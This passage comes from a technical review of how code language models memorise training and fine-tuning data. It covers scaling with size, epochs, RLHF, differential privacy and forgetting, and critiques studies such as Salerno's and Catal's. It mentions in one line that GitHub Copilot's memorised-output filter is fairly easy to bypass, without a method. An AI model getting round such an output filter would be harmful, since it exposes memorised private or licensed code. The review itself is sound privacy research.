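The measured rate then rises log-linearly, by the same number of points with each tenfold increase. Carlini and colleagues built their main sample from similar but narrower bands. If the argument holds, the larger model also reproduces everything the smaller one does, plus some rarer snippets. The argument is simplified, because real models have no sharp cut-off and some snippets are harder to memorise than others with the same number of copies. But it shows why the slope can depend as much on how a test samples repeated code as on the models.

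### Faster learning

Larger models also need fewer repetitions to memorise a text, as Tirumala and colleagues reported for ordinary language in 2022. Capacity does not explain this, because a small model with spare capacity also has room for a new sequence. Experiments on language data also cannot rule out that larger models learn a sentence faster only because they are better at predicting language.

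Random data rules out that possibility, and Nguyen and colleagues still found that larger models memorised sequences of a given frequency earlier in training. They counted a sequence as memorised once the model predicted 90% of its bits correctly. Each model tended to memorise rarer sequences later, but after fewer presentations than common ones. The models became more efficient at memorising during training.

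To check this, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new random ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance but recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. The largest single-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some of the new sequences after seeing them once. Nguyen and colleagues call this meta-memorisation. Efficiency improved at a similar pace in models of all sizes but kept improving for longer in larger ones.

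Part of the explanation is that the model's attention and feed-forward layers have different roles. The attention layers, which combine information from earlier positions, learn to represent which sequence the model is processing, and the feed-forward layers store what comes next. Only the ability to identify sequences carries over to new ones. In one experiment, Nguyen and colleagues restored the old feed-forward weights of a model that had forgotten the original sequences. The model again predicted those sequences better than chance, even with the newer attention weights.

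Their models are tiny and trained on bits, so the result may not carry over fully to code. It fits the CodeGen comparison, in which the same extra round of Python training helped larger models far more. Limited capacity could also explain that difference, if the smallest model had already reached its capacity.

### Better prediction

A larger model is also better at writing code it has never seen, so an extraction test would count some of its correct guesses as memorisation. We can check how much this matters by testing whether larger models also score higher on text outside their training data.

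Carlini and colleagues found no comparable growth with model size in GPT-2, their reference model, so they attribute the growth in GPT-Neo to memorisation.

The StarCoder2 models' scores on Salerno and colleagues' fine-tuning files, before any fine-tuning, provide a similar check for code. The models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters reproduced 2.4%, 1.9% and 2.3% of the spans that occurred only once in those files, so the larger models were no better at guessing the exact next 50 tokens. On spans with more than three duplicates, the rate rose from about 26% for the smallest model to 30% for the largest, compared with a gain of 6.6 points on StarCoder2's own training data.

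Better prediction explains almost none of that gain if the unique spans are the right control, and a little over half if the repeated spans are. The repeated spans are closer to the training test in how often they recur, but many are licences that the models had probably memorised elsewhere. The true share is therefore probably below half, at least for exact matches in Java.

*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* uses a test that discounts text a model would find likely anyway. The number of sequences that passed this stricter test rose with model size, but more slowly than the number of extractable sequences, so a smaller share of extractable sequences counted as memorised. The paper attributes this to larger models generalising from common text or near-duplicates. These two causes are quite different, since a model that learned a passage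 from a near-duplicate has still memorised most of it.

The choice of match rule also matters when comparing model sizes. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compares Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, trained under the same conditions. Exact matches were too rare in the smaller model for a stable comparison, so the study used ROUGE-L, which scores the longest series of tokens that two texts share in the same order. The larger model scored higher, but a model can raise its ROUGE-L score by guessing more tokens correctly without ever reproducing a full passage.

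### A counterfactual comparison of two sizes

The OLMo-3 results from *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* come closest to separating memorisation from prediction. Meeus and colleagues ran the same checkpoint comparison on 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on identical data. Excluding the functions each model could already write removes most of the advantage a larger model gets from being better at programming.

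Counterfactual near-verbatim memorisation was still up to 50% lower in the smaller model, depending on the dataset. The share of functions whose behaviour the model reproduced in different words ranged across datasets from 0.7% to 2.8% for the smaller model and from 1.0% to 3.4% for the larger.

The near-verbatim gap is tiny in absolute terms, at most about half a percentage point, because the larger model's rates were no higher than 1.0%. The relative gap is substantial. If a 4.6-fold increase in size doubles the rate, a tenfold increase would nearly triple it, which is between the figures for CodeGen-Multi and CodeGen-Mono in the first table. However, this estimate uses the largest of the measured gaps.

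The counts behind these rates are also small. A rate of 0.5% on 5,000 functions is 25 functions, and half of that is 12 or 13, so chance could account for much of the gap in any one dataset. The later training may also have improved the larger model's general coding ability more than the smaller one's, so some of its new matches may be guesses. Still, the gap is good evidence that larger models retain more of the specific code they see in training, though it does not show whether this is because they have more capacity or because they learn more from each exposure.

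### Current frontier models

Extrapolating from older families to today's largest models gives very different answers depending on the family. On the same test, the CodeGen-Mono trend line reaches 100% recall at 3.7 trillion parameters, while the CodeGen-Multi line is at 58% for that size. Developers of the leading closed models also keep their training data and, usually, their parameter counts secret, so outsiders can't draw a proper test sample or plot recall against size. Al-Kaswan and colleagues note that GitHub Copilot has a filter against memorised output, though it is fairly easy to bypass. A test of Copilot would therefore measure the filter as well as the model.

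In February 2026, OpenAI used another method to test whether models had memorised code from SWE-bench Verified, a set of public bug reports and repairs. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, adjusting its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the original repair, a separate model checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

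Some of those cases are more convincing than others. Given a fragment of a bug report about a missing username, GPT-5.2 produced the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password, but a good programmer might have guessed that. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash supplied details of the bug report, the corrected pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, along with the lines below it. These last two results are hard to explain unless the models had trained on the material.

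OpenAI gives no rates and does not compare sizes, so the result shows that frontier models retain some specific code, but not that larger size makes them retain more. OpenAI also found that recall depends heavily on the material. On SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, the same method found far fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. OpenAI does not establish why, but the difference is more likely to come from how often the models trained on each benchmark than from model size, because both benchmarks were tested in the same way.

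## How models memorise their fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning usually takes a model through a small dataset several times at the end of its training, which makes that data unusually easy to memorise. Two claims about this memorisation rest on weaker evidence than it first appears. Catal and colleagues report that the set of memorised snippets stabilises over successive epochs. Salerno and colleagues report that smaller models memorise more of their fine-tuning data than larger ones, which would reverse the pattern in pre-training.

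### Growth from one epoch to the next

Salerno and colleagues tested each StarCoder2 model with 100-token prompts before fine-tuning and after each of three epochs. The final memorisation rates match those for spans with more than three copies, so these figures describe heavily repeated code.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 26.3% | 45.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
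| StarCoder2-7B | 24.9% | 40.8% | 52.7% | 57.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 30.0% | 54.9% | 56.7% | 60.9% |

The two smaller models made about half of their total gain in the first epoch, and the largest made about four-fifths. Salerno and colleagues also checked the loss on held-out code after every epoch and found that it did not rise. Many developers stop training when that loss starts to rise, so they would have had no warning here of the growing memorisation.

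Part of the slowdown may come from the training schedule rather than from the models having little left to memorise. Salerno and colleagues used a linear schedule for the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. If the rate fell to zero by the end of training, as it usually does under such a schedule, its average in the third epoch was a fifth of its average in the first.

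### Has the set of memorised snippets settled?

Consolidation is a claim about which snippets a model has memorised, and a total cannot show that. Suppose a model reproduces 100 snippets after the third epoch and 110 after the fourth. It may have kept all 100 and added 10, or lost 40 and gained 50. A simple statistic separates these cases:

retention = snippets memorised at both epochs / snippets memorised at the earlier epoch

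Retention is 100% if the model kept every memorised snippet and 60% if it lost 40% of them. If the set of memorised snippets is stabilising, retention should rise towards 100% and the model should memorise fewer new ones with each epoch.

The evidence for code is a single graph by Catal and colleagues, which plots exact and fuzzy matches for the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama over six epochs. They report that the model memorised some snippets and forgot others at different stages, but that the set of memorised snippets became more stable as fine-tuning went on. They give no figure for how much the set changed, and no such graph for their other five models.

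Salerno and colleagues' totals don show how many memorised spans a model retains from one epoch to the next. StarCoder2-15B had memorised 549 of the 1,000 spans after the first epoch and 567 after the second. These add up to 1,116, so at least 116 spans must be in both sets, which means the model retained between 21% and 100% of the first set.

Random sampling may also have produced some of the turnover that Catal and colleagues saw. If a model reproduces a snippet in 20% of attempts, it has a 67% chance of reproducing it at least once in five attempts. About a third of such snippets would then seem to vanish by the next epoch, even if the model had not changed. If further training raised the chance per attempt to 50%, only 3% would seem to vanish. The set of memorised snippets would therefore appear to stabilise, even though the model had lost none of them and had only become more likely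 to reproduce them. Greedy decoding avoids this problem, so Salerno and colleagues could measure retention more reliably using the checkpoints they saved after each epoch.

The set of memorised examples could also stabilise because the learning rate falls, since any model's weights barely change near the end of such a schedule. To rule this out, someone would have to train at a constant rate and check whether retention still rises.

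Consolidation is still plausible. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found something similar over a much longer period of training. It suggests that most of the mechanisms for memorisation form early, and that later steps largely refine and maintain existing memories instead of building new ones. However, that study did not examine code models during fine-tuning. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, concludes that "very basic gaps remain" in the understanding of how memorisation develops.

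### Which snippets a model picks up

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* shows that prediction before fine-tuning works well, so chance does not largely decide which snippets end up in the settled set. The study fine-tuned three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters for one epoch on a million 128-token sequences from The Stack, a public collection of source code. It then tested them with 50-token prompts and greedy decoding, excluding sequences that the original model could already reproduce. The models had newly memorised between 2.6% and 4.0% of the sequences.

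The researchers trained a classifier to predict these sequences using only measurements of the original model. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than guessing.

| Information given to the classifier | AUC for code, across the three models |
|---|---|
| Compressed size under zlib | 0.62 to 0.64 |
| The original model's loss on the sequence | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| The effect of one trial training step | 0.91 to 0.95 |
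| All of these | 0.94 to 0.97 |

Memorised sequences compressed better on average, but compressed size alone predicted memorisation only slightly better than chance. The original model's surprisal was a much better predictor. The researchers had removed near-duplicates from the classifier's data, so the number of copies does not explain this difference.

For the trial step, the researchers trained the original model on one sequence, measured how much its loss on that sequence fell, and then discarded the change. For between 42% and 53% of the memorised code sequences, the fall was in the top quarter for sequences with a similar starting loss. A snippet whose loss falls unusually far after one step is therefore a likely candidate for memorisation, even if its starting loss is fairly high.

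Another 11% to 25% of the memorised sequences had a starting loss below 0.1 per token, which corresponds to an average probability of about 90%. The original model could already reproduce many of these almost word for word, so fine-tuning added very little. Catal and colleagues' filter has the same gap, so the original model could also have been close to reproducing some of their newly memorised snippets.

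Repetition of short runs of tokens seems to affect memorisation even among sequences that are similarly easy for a model to learn. The study also compared memorised sequences with others that had a similar starting loss and a similar response to the trial step. For Pythia, the study took code sequences with an average response and counted how often the eight-token runs in each suffix occurred elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. The median count was about 13,000 for memorised sequences and 298 for the others.

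When the researchers removed the 10% of code sequences that the classifier ranked as most at risk of being memorised and fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 1.5B again, the memorisation rate roughly halved, from 3.72% to 1.87%. Removing a random 10% lowered it only to 3.65%. Across all the kinds of text in the study, removing the flagged sequences raised perplexity on held-out text by at most 1.6%.

### Do smaller models memorise more?

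Salerno and colleagues conclude that smaller models are more exposed to extraction of fine-tuning data, and recommend larger models to anyone worried about leaks. They base this on how many percentage points each model gained from fine-tuning. Their own results at different levels of duplication mostly point the other way:

| Copies in the fine-tuning data | Gain for 3B | Gain for 7B | Gain for 15B |
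|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 points | 4.2 points | 5.2 points |
| 2 | 17.2 points | 18.1 points | 27.7 points |
| 3 | 32.9 points | 34.8 points | 41.7 points |
| More than 3 | 36.8 points | 32.9 points | 30.9 points |

The gain rises with model size in every row except the last, and the claim depends on that row. Even there, the 15-billion-parameter model had gained more after one epoch, 24.9 points against 19.6 for the 3-billion-parameter model. The smaller model overtook it only in the second epoch, when the larger model gained 1.8 points. The final rates of 63.1% and 60.9% are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

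The result also depends on the length of the prompt. With 250 tokens, as noted earlier, the larger model has the higher final rate (88.8% against 81.5%) and the smaller one still has the slightly larger gain. But the smaller model started from a lower rate and so had more room to improve. We can correct for this by dividing each gain by the share of spans that the model could not reproduce before fine-tuning:

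| Prompt length | 3B | 15B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 50% | 44% |
| 150 tokens | 56% | 58% |
| 200 tokens | 64% | 71% |
| 250 tokens | 73% | 81% |

The smaller model leads on this measure only with the shortest prompt, possibly because 100 tokens of heavily repeated code match several training files, so a model that has memorised more of those files has more wrong files it could continue with. Salerno and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used the same learning rate for all three model sizes, which may not suit each size equally well.

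A larger experiment supports the opposite conclusion. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* fine-tuned five Qwen-2.5 models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the same million code sequences. The memorisation rate m followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

m ∝ N^0.43

A tenfold increase in size therefore multiplies the rate by 10^0.43, or about 2.7. With only five sizes, the exponent is uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.72 allows any factor between 1.4 and 5.2. The whole interval is above zero, so the rate does rise with size. The power law fits these rates better than the log-linear relation that Carlini and colleagues found in pre-training. The 14-billion-parameter model memorised 93% to 95% of the sequences that the smallest model memorised, plus many others.

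The two studies agree well on unique spans, where they are most comparable. Going from 3 to 15 billion parameters is a fivefold increase, which corresponds to a factor of 5^0.43, or 2.0. Salerno and colleagues' gain for unique spans roughly doubled, from 2.5 to 5.2 points. The match may be partly luck, because the languages, models and number of epochs differ. The ratio is smaller for spans with more copies, as it must be when rates get closer to 100%.

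Catal and colleagues likewise found more memorisation in the larger model of each pair. Small models may still catch up with or overtake larger ones on text they train on many times, and training for more epochs on the most repeated spans would test that. For ordinary fine-tuning data, a company has no good reason to expect a larger model to leak less.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

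Developers often follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs roughly as people would, then adjust the code model so that its outputs score well. A penalty keeps the code model's probabilities close to those of the fine-tuned version it started from.

Pappu and colleagues measured how much code a model memorises at each stage. They had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 Python examples about cryptography, and used a little over half to test recall of ordinary lines of code. The rest contained file paths, and in about half of those they substituted one of 100 invented paths that look personal, such as `/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX`. As in their definition of counterfactual memorisation, they counted an output as memorised only if a control model did not also produce it.

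| How the model learned from the examples | Lines of code memorised | Personal-looking paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning, Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through the reward model, Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

Using the examples only to train the reward model cut memorisation of code lines by about 95%, probably because the reward model passes on very little information. Direct fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make each token of the training text more likely. In reinforcement learning, the code model writes its own output and receives a score for it. If a training line has a surprisal of 20 bits, the model would write it by plain sampling about once in a million attempts, so it would almost never be rewarded for it.

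Distillation trains a small model to match a larger model's probabilities, which gives it detailed guidance at every token. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter one memorised 3.70% of the code, almost the same as the 3.72% from direct fine-tuning. An indirect training signal this detailed does not prevent memorisation.

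Direct preference learning skips the reward model and trains the code model on preferred and rejected outputs. Pappu and colleagues tested a version called identity preference optimisation, which produced about as much memorisation of code lines as direct fine-tuning. The comparison is imperfect because the preference-learning test used Gemma models instead of Gemini Nano-1. Its control was the original Gemma, which had not been fine-tuned on this kind of code, so some of the new matches may come from a general improvement at writing such code. The slightly higher rate for the larger Gemma could be due to chance.

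Some prompts used in reinforcement learning also leaked, but fewer than 0.5%, even after 70 epochs. Pappu and colleagues repeated the main tests with larger models and found similarly low rates.

RLHF is less effective against code that the model has already memorised in fine-tuning. One fine-tuned model had memorised 319 lines, and after reinforcement learning on other data it still reproduced between 43% and 47% of them. These figures do not support the abstract's claim that such examples stay memorised "in the majority of cases". The fine-tuned model reproduced the personal-looking paths in 54.8% of its outputs. After reinforcement learning, that rate was unchanged under the strongest penalty, but fell to 46.8% under a medium one and 12.6% under the weakest.

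A weak penalty can remove memories, but it can also make the model's output useless. In a separate run with the weakest penalty, the code model ended up writing only `#`, the character that starts a Python comment. Pappu and colleagues think this happened because 40% to 50% of the lines that the reward model had learned to favour were comments.

### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy offers a way to test why models memorise fine-tuning data. If memorisation depends on individual snippets pulling the weights towards their exact text, then limiting that pull should reduce it. The usual method changes each training step in two ways. It first computes a separate gradient g for every example and shortens any that exceed a fixed length C, which is called clipping:

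clipped gradient = g × min(1, C / length of g)

Catal and colleagues set the clipping limit C to 1.5, so a gradient of length 6 shrinks to a quarter of its length and one of length 1 is unchanged. The method then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size to get the update. A snippet that the model predicts poorly tends to produce a long gradient, so clipping mainly limits the updates that would store unusual text, and the noise obscures the remaining influence of any single example.

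Together, the two steps give a formal guarantee. For any set of possible outcomes of training,

P(outcome with the example) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without it) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure and a lower ε means stronger privacy. Catal and colleagues used values of 0.1, 1 and 10 for ε, which allow one example to multiply the probability of an outcome by about 1.1, 2.7 and 22,000. Suppose a model trained without a certain file has a one-in-a-million chance of ending up able to reproduce the password in it. Leaving δ aside, training on the file could raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million with ε at 1, but to as much as 2.2% with ε at 10.

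The guarantee is weaker for repeated text. If a line occurs in k training examples, the limit for all its occurrences together is roughly e^(kε). Catal and colleagues cut their files into windows of 1,024 tokens with a stride of 256. If this means a new window starts every 256 tokens, most lines occur in four examples even without copying.

The reductions in memorisation reported earlier (about 70% for licences, 100% for import statements and 20% for control flow) came at the mildest setting, ε = 10. The formal guarantee at this setting is too loose to explain such large reductions, so they must come from the practical effects of clipping and noise.

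The drop was largest for licences and import statements, which is also unexpected because these are usually the most repetitive categories. When many examples contain the same text, their clipped gradients point in similar directions and add up, while the noise stays the same, so differential privacy should suppress common text less than rare text. The filter may explain part of this result, if it had already removed the most common licences and imports. Guessing may also explain part of it, since most control-flow matches were only approximate.

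In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) separated the effect of clipping from that of noise. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on text that contained email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. The table shows the lowest tested number of copies at which an attacker could recover at least half of the addresses and phone numbers.

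| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma-1B | Never | Never | Never |

Clipping delayed extraction in two of the models but did not prevent it. When Noor and colleagues also added noise, they recovered nothing, even at 50 copies. VaultGemma, whose developers had already used differential privacy in pre-training, did not reach the threshold under any method. The noise seems to provide most of the protection, at least for short personal details. The study did not test code, and its most repeated group had only 80 addresses and numbers, so it could have missed a true extraction rate of a few per cent.

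### Privacy or less learning?

A model that learned nothing from its fine-tuning data would not memorise any of it. So to show that differential privacy specifically reduces memorisation, researchers have to show that the model still learned the general patterns in the data.

Catal and colleagues' statistics are equally consistent with a general loss of learning. They compared the six models with and without differential privacy using a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. If differential privacy had no effect, each model would be equally likely to memorise more or less, which gives 2^6 = 64 equally likely patterns. All six models change in the same direction in two of these, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. Catal and colleagues report exactly this value for ε at 0.1 and at 1, which shows that every model memorised less, but not how much less. They give no such value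 for ε = 10, the setting behind the category figures. A separate analysis across all the settings gave p < 0.001, so the overall drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same test gave the same value, 0.031, for perplexity on held-out code, so every model trained with the two stricter settings was also worse than its ordinary counterpart at predicting new code from the same repositories.

Catal and colleagues argue that the loss hardly matters, because the models' scores did not change significantly on either HumanEval, a general set of 164 programming problems, or a set of 45 problems taken from the fine-tuning data. However, a significance test on six models could easily miss a moderate difference. Equal scores are also evidence of learning only if ordinary fine-tuning improves the scores.

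Hugging Face's *CodeDP-CPT*, a page of results for a later set of code models, reports how often Granite-4.0-H-Tiny solved a programming task at the first attempt. The original model solved 13.5%. Further training on code without privacy lowered this to 10.1%, while training with differential privacy gave 13.7% at ε = 3 and 14.5% at ε = 8. The private training may have avoided the drop because it barely changed the model, so these results are not clear evidence that it worked.

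The same page reports that differential privacy greatly reduced memorisation. The test measured how well StarCoder2-7B could distinguish random strings hidden in its training data from strings it had never seen. The AUC was 1.00 after ordinary training and 0.52 with differential privacy at ε = 8, barely better than guessing. Because the strings were random, this is good evidence that the model trained with differential privacy retained almost nothing about them.

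StarCoder2-7B also learned less about ordinary code when trained with privacy. Its loss on held-out code was 0.745 without privacy and 0.841 with it. That gap of 0.096 per token adds up to 4.8 over 50 tokens, which makes a typical passage of that length about 120 times less likely under plain sampling (e^4.8 ≈ 120). Learning slightly less in general can therefore remove many exact matches, even if privacy has no special effect on memorisation.

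The best evidence that a model can still learn when fine-tuned with differential privacy comes from *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (Grigorenko, Stanojević et al., 2026). The researchers, at the programming-tools company JetBrains, fine-tuned Mellum, a 4-billion-parameter model, on the company's own Kotlin code and measured how well an attacker could tell which snippets were in the training data. The attacker's AUC was 0.901 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.606 with differential privacy. On three measures of completion quality, the differentially private model kept between 70% and 92% of the improvement from ordinary fine-tuning.

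The ordinary model also trained on far more data than the private one, 8 million examples compared with 80,000, because Grigorenko and colleagues stopped training the private model when it had used up its privacy budget. An ordinary model trained on the same 80,000 examples might have kept as much of the improvement as the private one did, and might also have been harder to attack. Their ε of about 30 gives almost no formal protection, so the result depends entirely on how the method performs in practice.

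A fairer experiment would compare models that have learned equally well. Researchers could stop ordinary fine-tuning when the model's loss on held-out code matched that of the finished private model, then run the extraction test on both models. If the private model still reproduced fewer snippets, differential privacy would be reducing memorisation by more than its effect on learning explains. Catal and colleagues tracked loss and memorisation by epoch for CodeLlama 7B, so they may already have the data to make this comparison for that model.

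## What fine-tuning does to code memorised earlier

As a model memorises its fine-tuning data, it stops reproducing much of the code it memorised in pre-training. Fine-tuning may overwrite the old code, or the code may still be in the weights even though the usual prompts no longer elicit it. If it is still there, a low extraction rate after fine-tuning does not show that the original training data is safe.

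### How much StarCoder2 lost

Salerno and colleagues ran their pre-training test on each StarCoder2 model before fine-tuning and after every epoch. The table shows the share of the 1,000 pre-training spans that each model reproduced from 100-token prompts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After epoch 1 | After epoch 2 | After epoch 3 | Final rate as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
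| StarCoder2-3B | 38.9% | 8.7% | 10.8% | 10.5% | 27% |
| StarCoder2-7B | 39.5% | 1.5% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 29% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 45.5% | 14.5% | 14.3% | 15.5% | 34% |

The largest model reproduced 455 spans before fine-tuning and 155 after three epochs, so it lost at least 300 of the 455, or about two-thirds. Salerno and colleagues write that it lost about 30% of the spans it could previously reproduce, but 30 is the fall in percentage points.

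The 7-billion-parameter model fell to 1.5% after one epoch and then rose to 11.0%. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a model needs more than one epoch to adjust to unfamiliar data before it can complete code well again. They also point to this version's generally weak performance. But the same checkpoint reproduced 40.8% of the repeated spans from the new files, so it had not simply lost the ability to complete Java.

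The largest model's average BLEU score fell from 71.4 to 54.4 out of 100, a much smaller drop than in its exact match rate. Wrong answers also earn a fair BLEU score, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that most of the lost spans are now near misses. If the average is taken over spans and an exact match counts as 100, the outputs that did not match scored about 48 before fine-tuning and 46 after it. The model therefore seems to reproduce the lost spans about as poorly as those it already failed to match before fine-tuning.

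### Why licences faded most

The losses were very uneven across the categories of code:

| Category | 3B before | 3B after | Share left | 15B before | 15B after | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 68.6% | 6.5% | 9% | 75.8% | 12.1% | 16% |
| Documentation | 18.5% | 2.3% | 13% | 30.1% | 9.2% | 31% |
| Data carriers | 75.6% | 18.9% | 25% | 81.1% | 28.7% | 35% |
| Code logic | 29.6% | 13.7% | 46% | 35.1% | 16.0% | 46% |

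After fine-tuning, code logic kept a larger share of its original memorisation rate than data carriers did in all three models. Salerno and colleagues nevertheless describe data carriers as the category least affected by forgetting. Data carriers had the highest remaining rate in two of the three models. The models may have predicted some of the code logic rather than recalled it, since fine-tuning on Java makes a model better at predicting Java.

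It is odd that licences fade most, because they are usually the most repeated text in a code collection and repetition by itself seems to slow forgetting. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) inserted random strings into a small language model's training data, with between 1 and 100 copies of each, and then continued training on other text. The strings with more copies took longer to fade, so something else about licences must make them vulnerable.

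The most likely reason that recall of the old licences falls is that fine-tuning trains the model on other licences with similar wording. StarCoder2's developers left out code under strong copyleft licences, and Salerno and colleagues took their fine-tuning files from repositories with those licences. The new files therefore have different legal text at the top, where the old files had theirs, but the notices share some phrases. For example, "is distributed" is followed by "on an 'AS IS' basis" in the Apache notice and by "in the hope that it will be useful" in the GNU notice. Training on thousands of GNU notices makes the GNU continuation more likely. For the 3-billion-parameter model, recall of licences from the new files rose from 107 to 185 out of 284, while recall of the old ones fell from 85 to 8 out of 124.

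This would also explain why documentation faded almost as much in the two smaller models. Documentation is also English text inside comments, and it made up another 291 of the 917 labelled spans from the new files. A simple experiment could test this explanation by fine-tuning on the same files with the comments removed and checking whether the old licences remain memorised.

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* offers a related mechanism. It compared memorised sequences that occur more than five times in the training data of the Pythia models with those that occur five times or fewer. For each sequence, it measured whether a training step on other data moved the weights in a direction that helped or harmed recall. On average, the effect was close to zero for the rarer sequences. For the repeated ones it was harmful through most of training,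 especially in the lowest layers, so these sequences needed further copies to repair the damage. Fine-tuning on files that lack the old licences would remove the copies that repair this damage.

The study included only 32 sequences of each kind and excluded code, so it is suggestive at best. Its result does not necessarily conflict with that of Jagielski and colleagues. Their strings were random and shared little with the rest of the data, whereas text that people often repeat tends to resemble other text, so later training is more likely to interfere with the model's memory of it.

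Exact matching may also exaggerate the loss of licences, because a model fails the test even if fine-tuning has changed only the line breaks or comment markers in the licence it produces.

### Prose memorised before code

The CodeGen models show what happens over longer periods of training. Al-Kaswan and colleagues ran their prose test, drawn from the Pile, on the versions released after training on the Pile, then on code in several languages, and finally on Python:

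| Approximate size | After the Pile | After mixed code | After Python | Final rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 29.5% | 24.8% | 14.9% | 51% |
| 2.8 billion | 57.5% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 70.8% | 41.4% | 17.5% | 25% |
| 16 billion | 77.9% | 35.1% | 22.3% | 29% |

Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that data from the first stage can still leak after later training, especially from larger models. The largest model does have the highest final rate, but the two largest kept little more than a quarter of their original rate, while the smallest kept half. Among the StarCoder2 models, however, the largest kept the largest share, so the share kept does not consistently rise or fall with model size.

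General skill at predicting prose explains very little of the remaining recall, since GPT-2 models, which had not trained on the Pile, scored at most 1.8% on the same test. Renewed exposure is harder to rule out, because the test probably contains some open-source licences and code, and the later training stages would have included more copies of them. Without a breakdown by type of text, we cannot tell how much of the largest model's final 22.3% recall is of prose it last saw in its first stage.

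GPT-Neo with 125 million parameters reproduced 17.2% of the prose test, while GPT-Code-Clippy, the same model after further training on code, reproduced none of it. GPT-Code-Clippy had apparently become bad at continuing prose of any kind. Its BLEU score was only 14.8, compared with 32.8 for the smallest GPT-2, which had never trained on the test material. A model in that state would fail the test even if its weights still contained the memorised text, so the result does not show that the further training erased it.

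### Erased or hidden

An exact match rate can fall sharply even when the model changes little. Suppose a model gives 49 tokens of a 50-token suffix a probability of 99% each and the remaining token 60%. Greedy decoding reproduces the suffix. If fine-tuning lowers the 60% to 45% and raises a rival token to 50%, greedy decoding fails. But the chance of reproducing the suffix by plain sampling falls only from 37% to 27%, so the model retains most of what it memorised. After the wrong token, the model may also continue with different text, which would give a low BLEU score too.

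*Memorization Sinks* (2025) offers theoretical support for gradual erasure. It proves, for a simplified model, that the score of a memorised next token falls as training continues on other sequences, by an amount that depends on the number of further steps. StarCoder2's loss of memorised code does not follow this pattern. If its learning rate fell linearly to zero, the second and third epochs together accounted for about 44% of the total step size. Steady erasure should have caused a good part of the loss in those epochs, yet the largest model's memorisation rate rose by one point. This is only a rough argument, because the model has less left to learn from later passes over the same files.

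The 7-billion-parameter model provides better evidence that some code was hidden. It reproduced 15 old spans after the first epoch and 110 after the second, so at least 95 came back. Salerno and colleagues had excluded any test span that also occurred in the fine-tuning files. Shorter stretches of the same text could still have recurred there, particularly in licences, but the model had already trained on those stretches in the first epoch, when its recall collapsed. The weights therefore probably still held much of this code after the first epoch. However, this is one training run of one model, and nobody has repeated it.

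Longer prompts might seem to offer further evidence. After fine-tuning, the largest model reproduced 15.5% of the old spans with 100 tokens of prompt and 23.5% with 250, so the extra context brought back some code that the shorter prompt did not. But longer prompts help the original model as well:

| Model | Loss with 100-token prompts | Loss with 250-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-3B | 28.4 points | 33.3 points |
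| StarCoder2-7B | 27.9 points | 32.0 points |
| StarCoder2-15B | 30.0 points | 31.4 points |

The gap between the original and fine-tuned models did not shrink in any of the three. If the shorter prompts had failed only because they didn't identify the right file, 250-token prompts should have narrowed the gap. The gain from 15.5% to 23.5% is therefore weak evidence that the lost code was hidden.

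Experiments outside code show that models can partly recover forgotten material. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. When all the new answers came from one part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts with answers in the other part collapsed. Recall then partly recovered, although the model never saw those facts again, and finally declined slowly.

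Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small model of memory. Let h_a be the model's internal state when it receives a prompt about an old fact a. Early in fine-tuning, this state changes at the rate

dh_a/dt = −α × (average of δ_b over the new facts)

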